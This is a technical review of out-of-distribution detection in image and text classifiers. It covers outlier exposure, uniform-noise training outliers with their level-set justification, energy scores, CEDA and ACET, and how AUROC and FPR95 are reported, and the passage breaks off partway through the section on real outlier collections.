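# Outlier exposure and synthetic outliers from simple distributions: what these methods assume and where the assumptions fail

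## Inputs unlike the training data, and how a network is trained to recognise them

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when an input to a machine-learning model differs in kind from the data the model was trained on. An image classifier learns a fixed list of classes from labelled examples, called its in-distribution data, and standard practice assumes that every later input will come from the same distribution. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) calls this the closed-set assumption. It often fails in practice, for example when a patient has a disease that was missing from a diagnostic system's training data, or when a car's camera records an unfamiliar kind of object. Anomaly detection, novelty detection and open-set recognition are related fields that study much the same problem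 under different test protocols.

Retraining a classifier on examples from outside its classes can improve its detection of unfamiliar inputs. These training outliers may be real photographs, computer-generated images, random noise, or synthetic points in the network's feature space. Whoever chooses them has to guess what future unfamiliar inputs will look like.

### Why a classifier can be confidently wrong

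In *VOS*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran an object detector, a network that draws boxes around objects and names what is in each box, on a scene with a moose on a road. The detector had learned from a large set of driving scenes, with classes that included cars and stop signs but not moose. It assigned the moose to one of its known classes with high confidence.

Part of the reason is arithmetic. The last layer of a classifier outputs one number per class, the logit $f_k(x)$, and the softmax function turns the $K$ logits into probabilities:

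$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The network's probabilities sum to one over the known classes, so it has no output for "none of these". It could still indicate uncertainty by assigning a probability of one tenth to each of ten classes, but ordinary training does not encourage this. Every training example has a correct class, and the loss falls as the probability of that class rises.

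The rest of the reason is which features the network learns. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) imagine a classifier that tells cars from trucks and is given a picture of a dog. If the dog shares some of the features that separate trucks from cars, the classifier confidently labels it a truck. They also tested a network trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks. It produced much the same internal features for dogs as for cats, and a detector using those features did barely better than chance. They attribute such failures to confusing uncertainty about which known label is correct with uncertainty about whether any label applies. In a photograph of two familiar objects, for example, it is very unclear which label is correct, but there is no doubt that a known label applies. They doubt that training on outliers fixes the problem,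 because the network still chooses from the same set of labels.

The moose example makes object detectors look slightly better than they are, because the detector at least reacted to the animal. Object detectors learn to treat anything unlabelled as background, as Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues point out in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026), so they often draw no box around an unknown object. There is then no prediction to which a confidence score could apply. Most of the research is on whole-image classification, which avoids this problem because the classifier always gives an answer.

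### Scores for unfamiliarity

A detector needs one number per input and a threshold. The simplest choice is the maximum softmax probability, the largest of the $p_k(x)$, with low values counting as suspicious. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy score instead:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)}$$

Energy is low when at least one logit is large, which is typical of familiar inputs. Adding a constant to all the logits changes the energy but not the softmax probabilities, so the two scores can disagree. Logits of 10, 2 and 1 give a maximum probability of 0.9995, and so do logits of 5, −3 and −4, but the energies are about −10 and −5. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a classifier of everyday objects gave one of its own test images a maximum probability of 1.0 and a photograph of a house number 0.99, while the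 energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

Other scores use the activations of the penultimate layer, just before the classification layer. The activations for one input form a point in feature space. A common score is the Mahalanobis distance from that point to the nearest class mean, which measures distance in each direction relative to the data's spread in that direction.

### Measuring a detector, and a trap in the numbers

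Papers on outlier detection mostly report two summary figures, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly drawn outlier is scored as more unusual than a randomly drawn in-distribution input, with ties counting half, so chance performance is 50%. FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is measured at a single threshold. The threshold is set to classify 95% of one group correctly, and FPR95 is the fraction of the other group misclassified at that threshold.

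Suppose a detector scores ten images, with higher scores meaning more unusual. The five in-distribution images score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9, and the five outliers score 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10. There are 25 ways to pair an outlier with an in-distribution image. The outlier has the higher score in 21 of them, so the AUROC is 84%.

For FPR95 it matters which group comes first. (With five images in a group, 95% rounds up to all five.)

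- Catch all the outliers by flagging every score of 5 or more. One of the five normal images, the 9, raises a false alarm, and FPR95 is 20%.
- Keep all the normal images by accepting every score up to 9. Four of the five outliers slip through, and FPR95 is 80%.

The same detector can be scored on the same data under two conventions. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018), which gave outlier exposure its name, counts false alarms on normal data when the threshold catches 95% of outliers. Most later papers count the outliers accepted when the threshold keeps 95% of normal data. Liu and colleagues do this, as do *In or Out?* (2023) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). An important exception is *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark that treats outliers as the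 positive class, as the 2018 paper does. In *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023), Becktor, Schöller and colleagues criticise papers for citing one another while switching conventions without saying so.

FPR95 figures from different papers are not directly comparable. For a plain classifier with the maximum-softmax score on the same ten-class dataset, Hendrycks and colleagues report an average of 34.9% and Liu and colleagues report 51.04%. Some of that gap comes from different test sets and some may come from the opposite way of counting, but the averages alone do not show how much each contributes. AUROC is unaffected by the way of counting because it depends only on how the detector ranks the inputs.

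One measure can also improve while the other worsens within a single paper. When Liu and colleagues replaced the softmax score with the energy score and tested on house numbers, FPR95 improved from 48.49% to 35.59%, but AUROC fell from 91.89% to 90.96%. The energy score did better at the one strict threshold used for FPR95 but slightly worse over the whole range of thresholds covered by AUROC.

### Near and far outliers, and the usual datasets

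Some outliers are much easier to detect than others. Near-OOD inputs resemble the training classes, as an unseen breed would for a dog-breed classifier, while far-OOD inputs, such as textures or noise, do not. In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) suspect that near-OOD inputs are both harder to detect and more dangerous. Their example is a new disease that a diagnostic system classifies as a known one.

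When the training data are small and simple, Zhang and colleagues sort test sets into near and far by how similar their content is to the training data. They found this too ambiguous for ImageNet, which has a thousand varied classes, so they sorted its test sets by how badly existing detectors performed on them. "Near" for ImageNet therefore partly reflects the weaknesses of past methods. The standard tests concern new classes, so a blurred photograph of a known class does not count as an outlier.

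The same few datasets recur throughout the field:

| Dataset | Contents | Usual role |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32×32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck | In-distribution |
| CIFAR-100 | The same format, with 100 different classes | In-distribution, or near-OOD for CIFAR-10 |
| SVHN | 32×32-pixel photographs of house numbers | Far-OOD for CIFAR; sometimes in-distribution |
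| Tiny ImageNet | 200 ImageNet classes at 64×64 pixels | Near-OOD for CIFAR; sometimes in-distribution |
| Textures, Places365 | Surface patterns; photographs of scenes | Far-OOD for CIFAR |
| ImageNet-1K | 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes | In-distribution |
| ImageNet-200 | 200 of those classes | In-distribution, with the other 800 as training outliers |
| SSB-hard, NINCO | 980 further ImageNet categories; 5,879 hand-picked images | Near-OOD for ImageNet |
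| 80 Million Tiny Images | Small photographs scraped from the web | Training outliers for CIFAR and SVHN |

The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew it after critics found offensive pictures in it, so newer work with real outliers uses substitutes.

### Training on outliers

Nearly all the methods share one objective, which Hendrycks and colleagues wrote down in general form. In its simplest version it reads:

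$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[L(f(x),y)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\big[L_{\text{out}}(f(x'))\big]$$

The left-hand term is the ordinary task loss on labelled in-distribution data. The right-hand term is a loss on the training outliers $x'$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Hendrycks and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, which hardly changed classification accuracy. In most image experiments, they trained an already trained classifier for ten more epochs. The training outliers have to differ from the test outliers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the first version of their benchmark included some of the same classes in both sets, which turned detection into ordinary supervised classification.

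Three forms of $L_{\text{out}}$ are common. The 2018 method uses the cross-entropy to the uniform label distribution,

$$L_{\text{out}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x'),$$

which is smallest when every class gets probability $1/K$. Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out what an ideally trained network would then output. Write $p(\text{in}\mid x)$ for the probability that $x$ is in-distribution rather than a training outlier. The output for class $y$ is

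$$p(\text{in}\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,\text{in}) + \frac{1}{K}\big(1-p(\text{in}\mid x)\big).$$

With ten classes, if an input has a 50% chance of being an outlier and is otherwise certainly a cat, the network should give "cat" a probability of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. The loss is still in use, though Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AOE* that uniform labels soften too much. They replace the uniform target with a smoothed copy of the network's own prediction, to preserve relations between classes, such as a school bus being more like a truck than a cat.

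The energy losses act on the energy score directly, and add a term for in-distribution inputs as well. Liu and colleagues penalise in-distribution inputs whose energy lies above a margin $m_{\text{in}}$ and outliers whose energy lies below a margin $m_{\text{out}}$:

$$\max\big(0,\,E(x)-m_{\text{in}}\big)^2 + \max\big(0,\,m_{\text{out}}-E(x')\big)^2$$

The margin $m_{\text{in}}$ must be lower than $m_{\text{out}}$ to open a gap between the energies of normal inputs and outliers. (The paper lists candidates of −3 to −7 for $m_{\text{in}}$ and −15 to −27 for $m_{\text{out}}$, which appear to be swapped.) Du and colleagues use no margins. They pass the energy through a small extra network and apply a logistic loss to its output, training it to classify inputs as normal or outliers.

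The remaining option is to add a "background" class, a $(K+1)$-th output whose training examples are the outliers. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which adds a sixth output of this kind to a plant-disease classifier, calls it a strong assumption that the outlier distribution is known and labelled at training time. An input can then be scored by the probability of the extra class or by the highest probability among the known classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend the second score when the test outliers are unknown, because it also uses what the classifier has learned about the known classes and so depends less on the particular outliers in training.

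The choice among these losses seems to make only a small difference. Hendrycks and colleagues found a reject class weaker than uniform labels. Bitterwolf and colleagues later compared the approaches with the same training outliers and closely matched training, which makes theirs the better test of the loss itself. They found small differences and no clear winner, and concluded that methods differ mainly in the choice of training outliers and in how they estimate the underlying quantities. The formula for the ideal output shows why the outliers matter so much. The network estimates $p(\text{in}\mid x)$ relative to the outliers in its training set, and the objective does not guarantee that the estimate holds for other kinds of outliers.

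Those outliers come from four sources:

- A simple prior, such as uniform or Gaussian noise over the input space, costs almost nothing to sample, on the assumption that a boundary learned against noise also excludes meaningful objects.
- Large collections of real images or text supply realistic outliers, on the assumption that their variety prepares the network for things the collection lacks.
- Virtual outliers are points sampled around the network's own features, on the assumption that real outliers land in the same parts of feature space.
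- Generative models produce whole synthetic images or texts, on the assumption that they can make something realistic that still lies outside the known classes.

What must be true of the world, the data and the network for each of these to work?

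## The case for uniform noise as the outlier distribution

To make uniform noise for data scaled so that every feature lies between 0 and 1, a computer picks each feature at random from that range and labels the result an outlier. The statistical case for noise holds even though such points look nothing like the moose or the new disease that a detector may encounter in use. Noise spreads evenly over the input space, so comparing normal data with it shows where the normal data are dense and where they are sparse. If the only assumption about anomalies is that they do not cluster, a detector needs no information beyond this density.

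### Detection as the estimation of a level set

Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, assume that "anomalies are not concentrated". Normal data cluster in certain regions, while anomalies may occur anywhere, so a detector should flag points where normal data are rare. It accepts a point $x$ as normal when the density of normal data there, $h_1(x)$, exceeds a chosen threshold $\rho$. The accepted region is a density level set, which Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, describe as the smallest region that holds a given share of the normal data. If anomalies are spread evenly, this region therefore accepts the smallest possible fraction of them for that share of normal data.

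In practice nobody knows $h_1$, and estimating a whole density takes more data than finding one of its level sets. Training a classifier is a way round this. Mix the normal data with artificial outliers of density $h_2$, and let $s$ be the share of normal points in the mixture. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{normal}\mid x) = \frac{s\,h_1(x)}{s\,h_1(x) + (1-s)\,h_2(x)}.$$

The best possible classifier answers "normal" when this probability exceeds one half, which happens when

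$$\frac{h_1(x)}{h_2(x)} > \frac{1-s}{s}.$$

The left-hand side is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable $x$ is as a normal point than as an artificial outlier. Uniform noise on the unit interval, square or cube has density 1 everywhere, so $h_2 = 1$ and the condition becomes $h_1(x) > \rho$, with $\rho = (1-s)/s$. The classifier that best separates normal data from uniform noise therefore accepts exactly the density level set, and the mixture proportions determine the threshold.

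For example, suppose the data have a single feature on $[0,1]$, and the density of normal points is a triangle with a peak of 2 in the middle, so that $h_1(x) = 4x$ up to 0.5 and $4(1-x)$ after it. With equal numbers of normal and noise points, $\rho$ is 1, and the accepted interval, where the density exceeds $\rho$, runs from 0.25 to 0.75. With five normal points per noise point, $\rho$ drops to 0.2 and the interval widens to run from 0.05 to 0.95.

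| Normal points per noise point | Threshold $\rho$ | Accepted interval | Normal data rejected | Noise accepted | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (0.25, 0.75) | 25% | 50% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 0.2 | (0.05, 0.95) | 1% | 90% | 15.8% |

An error of 37.5% would normally mean that a classifier had failed. Here it is the best that any classifier can do, because half of the noise lands where normal data are dense and nothing distinguishes it from them. The noise does its work by falling on both sides of the boundary. (One can also keep the samples as they are and weight the two kinds of error, which has the same effect as changing the proportions.)

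Engineers had been adding artificial outliers to their training data for years before this, for instance to detect network intrusions. Steinwart and colleagues justified the practice for cases where the artificial points come from the chosen reference distribution and the classifier weights them to match the threshold. They warn that generating the points in other ways may lead to poor results.

### A test that needs no real anomalies

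Treating detection as classification also lets developers compare or tune detectors without any real anomalies. The natural measure of a detector's error is the volume of the region where it disagrees with the true level set, but nobody can compute that volume because the true level set is unknown. Developers can instead measure how often a classifier confuses held-out normal data with fresh noise. Steinwart and colleagues proved that the volume of disagreement shrinks to zero exactly when this classification error approaches its minimum.

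They built such a detector from a support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time, and proved that it converges to the right level set for any density of the normal data as the amount of data grows. Their main practical test used 16 months of outgoing traffic from one working computer, summarised in 11,664 hourly records of 12 features each. Their detector and a mixture of Gaussian distributions performed about equally well, and both did much better than a single Gaussian and the one-class support vector machine, a popular method that learns from normal data alone.

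That comparison measured success by separation from uniform noise. The one-class machine was not built for that task, and Steinwart and colleagues admit that the measure may penalise it. The result is good evidence that a classifier trained on noise finds the level set in 12 dimensions, but the test included no known intrusions, so it does not show how many attacks such a detector would catch.

### What "uniform" commits one to

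Choosing uniform noise is itself an assumption, because whether noise is uniform depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose an engineer in the triangular example records $x^2$ instead of $x$ and draws uniform noise on the new scale. On the old scale, that noise has density $2x$, and the equal-mix classifier accepts everything from 0 to about 0.67. Readings near zero, among the rarest in the data, now pass as normal because the noise is also rare there. Steinwart and colleagues openly accept this consequence. They define an anomaly by the reference distribution and the threshold together, and the user picks both to suit the application.

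The best argument for uniform noise is that the alternatives usually rely on the same choice implicitly. Ruff and colleagues call the uniform distribution a "default uninformative prior" on anomalies, and point out that familiar methods already assume it. These include kernel density estimation, which builds a density by placing a small bump on every data point, and the one-class support vector machine. Anyone who flags low-density points without choosing an outlier distribution has in effect chosen the uniform one.

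A lemma by Bitterwolf and colleagues makes this exact. Let $\lambda$ be the number of noise points per normal point. The ideal discriminator between normal data and uniform noise gives each input the score

$$\frac{h_1(x)}{h_1(x) + \lambda},$$

which rises whenever $h_1(x)$ rises, whatever positive value $\lambda$ has. The true density and the ideal discriminator therefore put all inputs in the same order, and on any test set they have the same AUROC. The triangular example fits this: changing the mixture moved the threshold and left the ranking of the points alone.

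Bitterwolf and colleagues use the lemma as an argument against densities, because it suggests why density models had done badly at detecting unfamiliar images. In their view, a discriminator trained to separate a few classes of photographs from pure static is unlikely to learn anything useful about photographs of other classes. The lemma itself favors neither approach. It implies that, with perfect training and unlimited data, density scores and training on uniform noise succeed or fail together.

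The strength of the case for uniform noise depends on what the user wants to detect. If an anomaly means an input from a region where normal data are rare, the uniform reference cannot be wrong, since it is part of the definition. But users often want to detect real intrusions or diseases, and the uniform distribution is then a guess about where these lie. Steinwart and colleagues say that a detector can be almost perfect at finding low-density regions (the level-set problem) and very poor at finding such hidden classes. Ruff and colleagues add that a more informed guess can do better than the uniform one if it is faithful to the real anomalies. The case for noise is strongest when no informed guess is available.

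### Guarantees for neural networks

Support vector machines are no longer the usual tool, and for a long time no comparable theory covered neural networks. Zhou, Lau and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Detect Cyber Attacks*, supplied one for ReLU networks, whose units output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. They train such a network to separate $n$ normal points from $n'$ uniform noise points. The excess error, meaning the error beyond the unavoidable minimum, then shrinks in proportion to

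$$\min(n, n')^{-\frac{\alpha(q+1)}{d+\alpha(q+2)}},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Here $d$ is the number of features. The number $\alpha$ measures how smoothly the probability of being normal varies from place to place, and $q$ is large when that probability is seldom close to one half. The rate is optimal in the sense that no method can guarantee a faster one for all problems of the same smoothness. As the volume of disagreement with the true level set also goes to zero, the network provably learns the boundary of the normal region, although it has only ever seen normal data and noise.

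In this formula, the smaller of the two samples determines the rate, so there should be at least as many noise points as normal points, but using far more gives no further benefit. An earlier neural method used 30 or more noise points per normal point.

The theorem also shows how quickly the data requirement grows with dimension. Take $\alpha = q = 1$, which makes the exponent $2/(d+3)$, and ignore the logarithms. Halving the guaranteed error takes four times as much data with one feature and about 90 times as much with ten. With 119 features, the number in the main experiment by Zhou and colleagues, it takes about $2 \times 10^{18}$ times as much. The rate describes the worst case, and the requirement grows much more slowly for data with a very clean separation (a large $q$). Still, the theorem alone gives little reassurance at the dimension of even a small photograph.

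So the experiments matter more than the theorem here. The main dataset, NSL-KDD, contains records of network connections, and the model trained on 53,875 normal ones. Zhou and colleagues scored it by the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR), which has a maximum of 1. Random guessing gives an AUPR equal to the share of anomalies in the test data, so the baseline differs from attack to attack.

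| Attack | Random guessing | Network trained on noise | Isolation forest | Deep SVDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 0.431 | 0.907 | 0.942 | 0.860 |
| Probing | 0.197 | 0.937 | 0.923 | 0.848 |
| Remote access | 0.218 | 0.389 | 0.398 | 0.515 |
| Privilege escalation | 0.007 | 0.028 | 0.045 | 0.019 |

The other two methods in the table also train without real anomalies. An isolation forest flags points that a few random cuts separate from the rest, and Deep SVDD is a network that learns to map normal data close to a single point. The network trained on noise performs about as well as these methods, but not clearly better. On Kitsune, a newer collection of network attacks, it was the best of six methods for three of seven attacks. For two of those three, most of the other methods did no better than guessing.

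Raising the amount of noise to 30 points per normal point reduced AUPR to 0.799 for denial of service and 0.733 for probing. The theory predicts that this much noise is useless, but not that it is harmful. The theory gave less guidance on the size of the network. An early attempt with 27 layers failed to train, and the version in the table has three.

Zhou and colleagues also found that, with the classifier's natural threshold, accuracy on two of the four kinds of attack fell as the training set grew. They suggest that the network may learn what makes a record look realistic, which is enough to reject noise but puts real attacks on the normal side of the boundary because they look realistic too. When they raised the threshold until the detector flagged 5% of held-out normal data, accuracy improved with more data for every kind of attack. Adjusting the threshold can help only if attacks still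 score at least a little lower than normal traffic.

### Noise as a supplement to known anomalies

Lau, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, argue that uniform noise is useful even when a few real anomalies are available. They argue that training on the known anomalies alone causes two problems, and that adding uniform noise corrects both.

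One trouble is empty space. In their example the feature is blood pressure, and the known anomalies are patients whose pressure is too high. A new patient arrives with very low pressure. Few healthy people have such a reading, but even fewer of the known patients do, so the likelihood ratio $h_1/h_2$ is large and the classifier calls the patient healthy. Put numbers on it: on a scale from 0 to 1, let the density of healthy people at that reading be 0.01 and the density of known patients 0.0001. The ratio is 100. Now replace half of the anomaly class with uniform noise. The density of the anomaly class at that point becomes

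$$h_2 = 0.5 \times 0.0001 + 0.5 \times 1 \approx 0.5,$$

and the ratio falls to about 0.02. With equal numbers in the two classes, the patient is now an anomaly. The noise puts a floor under $h_2$ everywhere, so a region can no longer count as normal merely because the known anomalies are absent from it.

The other problem is with the function the network has to learn. If normal data are labeled $+1$ and anomalies $-1$, this function is the expected label at each point. Suppose known anomalies fill the interval from 0 to 0.5 and normal data the interval from 0.5 to 1, each with a triangular density. The expected label then jumps from $-1$ to $+1$ at 0.5. A ReLU network computes a continuous function, so it must differ from the expected label by at least 1 somewhere near the jump. If half of the anomaly class is uniform noise and the two classes have equal weight, the jump disappears. The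 expected label is then $-1$ up to 0.5, crosses zero at about 0.53 and rises to about 0.78 where normal data are densest.

With a continuous target, Lau and colleagues can prove the same optimal convergence rate as before, except that it now depends on the size of the smallest of three samples: the normal data, the known anomalies and the noise. The dimension $d$ enters the exponent in the same way, so adding features weakens the guarantee just as quickly.

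Of the two corrections, the one about the empty regions matters more, because a classifier with unlimited data would still get the patient with low blood pressure wrong. The jump mainly affects the proof, by making the bound on the error useless. The network may still do well. In the example, a cut at 0.5 separates the groups perfectly, and a network with a steep slope can come as close to that cut as one likes.

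Lau and colleagues tested the idea on five benchmarks. Three contain tables of measurements (NSL-KDD again, and datasets on thyroid disease and irregular heartbeat), MVTec contains photographs of manufactured products with defects, and AdvBench contains harmful texts. For each benchmark, they trained a classifier on normal data and known anomalies, with or without an equal amount of uniform noise, and also tested it on anomalies of other kinds. The classifier trained with noise had a higher AUPR on 19 of 24 unknown categories and 5 of 7 known ones.

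The gains were sometimes large. On NSL-KDD, the classifier without noise scored 0.345 on denial-of-service attacks it had not seen in training, which is worse than guessing. With noise it scored 0.793. On an unseen thyroid condition, noise raised the average score from 0.565 to 0.817 and made results much more consistent, cutting the standard deviation over repeated runs from 0.465 to 0.039. But too much noise obscures the known anomalies. On the one kind of network attack the classifier had seen in training, the score fell from 0.609 to 0.486 with noise, and to 0.298 with 20 noise points per real point.

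One noise point per thousand real ones was enough to lift the denial-of-service score to 0.744, most of the way to the final figure. This fits the blood-pressure argument, in which the noise only has to put some points in the empty regions. It fits the convergence theorem less well, because under the theorem such a small noise sample would limit the overall rate of convergence.

The count of 19 out of 24 is limited evidence about images for two reasons. Fourteen of the 24 categories are products in MVTec, and the classifier received 1,024 numbers that a large pretrained network had computed from each photograph, rather than the pixels themselves. The noise was uniform over those numbers. The benefit also depended on the detector. Lau and colleagues added noise to four other methods, and it helped two that resemble a plain classifier. A third, which combines a classifier with an autoencoder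 (a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it), improved on 18 of the 24 unknown categories, but 14 of those improvements came from MVTec. The fourth, also based on an autoencoder, improved on only 9.

### Noise images: CEDA and ACET

The classic work on noise in pixel space is *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018). Hein et al. proved that ReLU networks tend to be confident about inputs far from their training images. To make classifiers uncertain about such inputs, they trained them on noise images and penalised confidence on those images.

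Half of their noise images start as uniform random pixels, and half as training images with the pixels shuffled, which keeps the colours but destroys the picture. Each image is then blurred with a Gaussian filter between 1 and 2.5 pixels wide, because real images vary gradually from one pixel to the next. Blurring lowers the contrast, so a final step stretches the values back to the full range from 0 to 1. The result is a pattern of soft blotches with no recognisable content, rather than plain static.

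Their simpler method, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), fills half of each training batch with such images. The loss on a noise image $z$ is the logarithm of the highest class probability, $\max_k \log p_k(z)$. Like the uniform-label loss of outlier exposure, it is smallest when all classes are equally probable.

CEDA makes the network uncertain at the noise images it happens to see, and there may be confident spots right beside them. Adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET) searches for those spots. Its loss on a noise image is

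$$\max_{\|u-z\|_\infty \le 0.3}\; \max_k\, \log p_k(u).$$

The outer maximum is taken over all images $u$ in which no pixel differs from $z$ by more than 0.3. The training procedure approximates it by starting near $z$ and taking 40 steps of 0.0075 per pixel, each in the direction that most raises the network's confidence, without leaving the permitted range. The network then trains on the image with the highest confidence found. In tests the search ran for 200 steps, so the attack was stronger than any used in training.

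In the level-set argument of Steinwart and colleagues, noise has to fall among the normal data, as half of it did in the triangular example, or it cannot mark where the density crosses the threshold. Hein and colleagues instead rely on noise falling outside the data. Random images practically never look like photographs, so a penalty on noise should not interfere with classifying real inputs. This held on CIFAR-10, where the error rate was 8.87% with both ordinary training and CEDA, and 8.44% with ACET.

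Detection results for the CIFAR-10 classifier were much more mixed. Each cell gives the average confidence followed by the AUROC. A perfectly uncertain network would have a confidence of 0.10.

| Test input | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise images of the training kind | 0.83 / 82.7% | 0.10 / 100% | 0.10 / 100% |
| Noise after the adversarial search | 1.00 / 3.5% | 0.99 / 3.2% | 0.11 / 99.9% |
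| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.80 / 85.0% | 0.33 / 97.8% | 0.26 / 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.76 / 85.6% | 0.76 / 85.0% | 0.76 / 85.2% |
| Classrooms | 0.74 / 87.2% | 0.74 / 86.4% | 0.75 / 85.8% |
| ImageNet, without classes similar to CIFAR-10 | 0.76 / 85.8% | 0.75 / 85.3% | 0.74 / 85.9% |

The noise rows show why the adversarial search was worthwhile. CEDA looks perfect on fresh noise, but a small adjustment to the same images brings its confidence back to 0.99, while ACET withstands the adjustment. ACET also helped somewhat with adversarially altered photographs, which it had never trained on. It raised AUROC on those from 3.4% with ordinary training to 51.2%, though that is only chance level.

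For real images, the effect depends on the pair of datasets. Training on blotches lowered the CIFAR-10 network's confidence on house numbers, even though it had seen no real outliers in training, but not on the other three sets of photographs. The CIFAR-100 classifier showed the same pattern. With ACET, its AUROC rose from 71.0% to 91.2% on house numbers but only from 71.8% to 72.0% on CIFAR-10.

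For a classifier trained on house numbers, training on noise with ACET raised AUROC on all four sets of outlier photographs, from 93.5–94.5% to 97.1–99.7%. For a classifier of handwritten digits, AUROC reached 99.8% on pictures of clothing but only 91.2% on handwritten letters, up from 88.3%. Hein and colleagues note that confidence is harder to reduce on unfamiliar images that are structured like the training images.

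These results date from 2018 and come from small images and the networks of that time. They matter now mainly as the clearest early record of what noise can do in pixel space. Hein and colleagues knew of outlier exposure, which appeared the same year, but preferred noise to real images because it let them avoid assuming what the outliers would be.

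## The case for large collections of real outliers

Like Hein and colleagues, Hendrycks and colleagues assumed that future outliers are unknown, but they trained on real data instead of noise. They argue that it is hard to model everything a classifier might meet, while real images and texts are available in enormous quantities. A network that learns to distinguish its own classes from a wide variety of outliers may pick up cues that also work on outliers missing from the collection. They concluded that real, diverse data is enough, whereas the usual view had been that training outliers must be synthetic or carefully selected to lie close to the normal data.

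### The 2018 experiments

The classifiers for house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 used outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images. CIFAR-10 is a relabelled subset of that collection, so Hendrycks and colleagues removed every image that also appears in the CIFAR datasets. For Tiny ImageNet and Places365, the outliers came from ImageNet-22K, a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, with the images in ImageNet-1K removed. For the text classifiers, the outliers were single sentences from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

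Fine-tuning with the uniform-label loss lasted ten epochs for most image classifiers, five for Places365 and two for text. Because it was so short, the CIFAR experiments often used only about 1% of the 80 million images. Hendrycks and colleagues chose the weight of the outlier loss using artificial validation outliers, such as the average of two training images, or one training image cut into 16 squares and shuffled. Several earlier methods had tuned their settings separately for each kind of test outlier, which is impossible for outliers not yet seen.

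The table gives averages over all test outliers. False alarms are the normal inputs flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the outliers (90% for text).

| Normal data | False alarms before | False alarms after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 6.3% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% | 73.1% | 87.9% |
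| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 | 63.5% | 28.2% | 66.5% | 90.6% |
| 20 Newsgroups (posts on 20 topics) | 42.4% | 4.9% | 82.7% | 97.7% |
| TREC (questions of 50 types) | 43.5% | 0.8% | 82.1% | 99.3% |
| SST (film reviews) | 74.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 89.3% |

The best evidence that the cues carry over to new kinds of outliers comes from the house-number classifier. Its training outliers were photographs of natural scenes, yet outlier exposure cut its false alarm rate from 11.4% to 0.3% on icons and emojis, and from 6.4% to 0.1% on photographed letters and other characters.

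The CIFAR averages somewhat overstate the improvement, because three of the eight test sets are artificial patterns (two kinds of random pixels and one of blobs) that became very easy to detect. On the five sets of photographs alone, false alarms fell from 40.3% to 14.9% for CIFAR-10 and from 70.0% to 53.3% for CIFAR-100. False alarms barely changed on two near-OOD tests. The CIFAR-100 classifier's rate fell from 64.9% to 62.1% with CIFAR-10 images as the test outliers, and the Places365 classifier's rate rose from 87.3% to 87.5% on 69 scene categories it had not learned. The Tiny ImageNet classifier improved much more on the other 800 classes of ImageNet-1K, from 67.3% to 11.6%, but its training outliers came from the same parent database as those test images.

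Fine-tuning takes less compute than training with outliers from the start. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network the second way, false alarms fell further, to 6.15%, and the classification error was 4.26%, compared with 5.16% for ordinary training. In a test where half of the inputs were outliers, and so counted as mistakes, exposure also reduced the typical gap between a CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence and its accuracy from 19.4 to 9.3 percentage points.

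Outlier exposure does not need class labels. It improved an image density model, and in a word-level language model it cut the false alarm rate for detecting unfamiliar kinds of text from 48.5% to 1.0%. In a character-level language model, the rate fell only from 99.0% to 89.4%.

### Real outliers against noise and generated images

Hendrycks and colleagues also trained on synthetic outliers, which they made by distorting images with noise. The classifier quickly memorised the statistical pattern of the noise and became no better at detecting new outliers. They give no figures for this, but the finding roughly agrees with the mixed results of Hein and colleagues on CIFAR-10.

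They tested generated images more thoroughly, using a method by Kimin Lee and colleagues that trains the classifier together with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a network that learns to produce realistic images. On CIFAR-10, the false alarm rate was 32.3% for the plain classifier and 37.3% for the one trained with the GAN. Fine-tuning the GAN-trained classifier on real outliers lowered its rate to 11.8%. On CIFAR-100, the three rates were 66.6%, 66.2% and 49.0%, in the same order.

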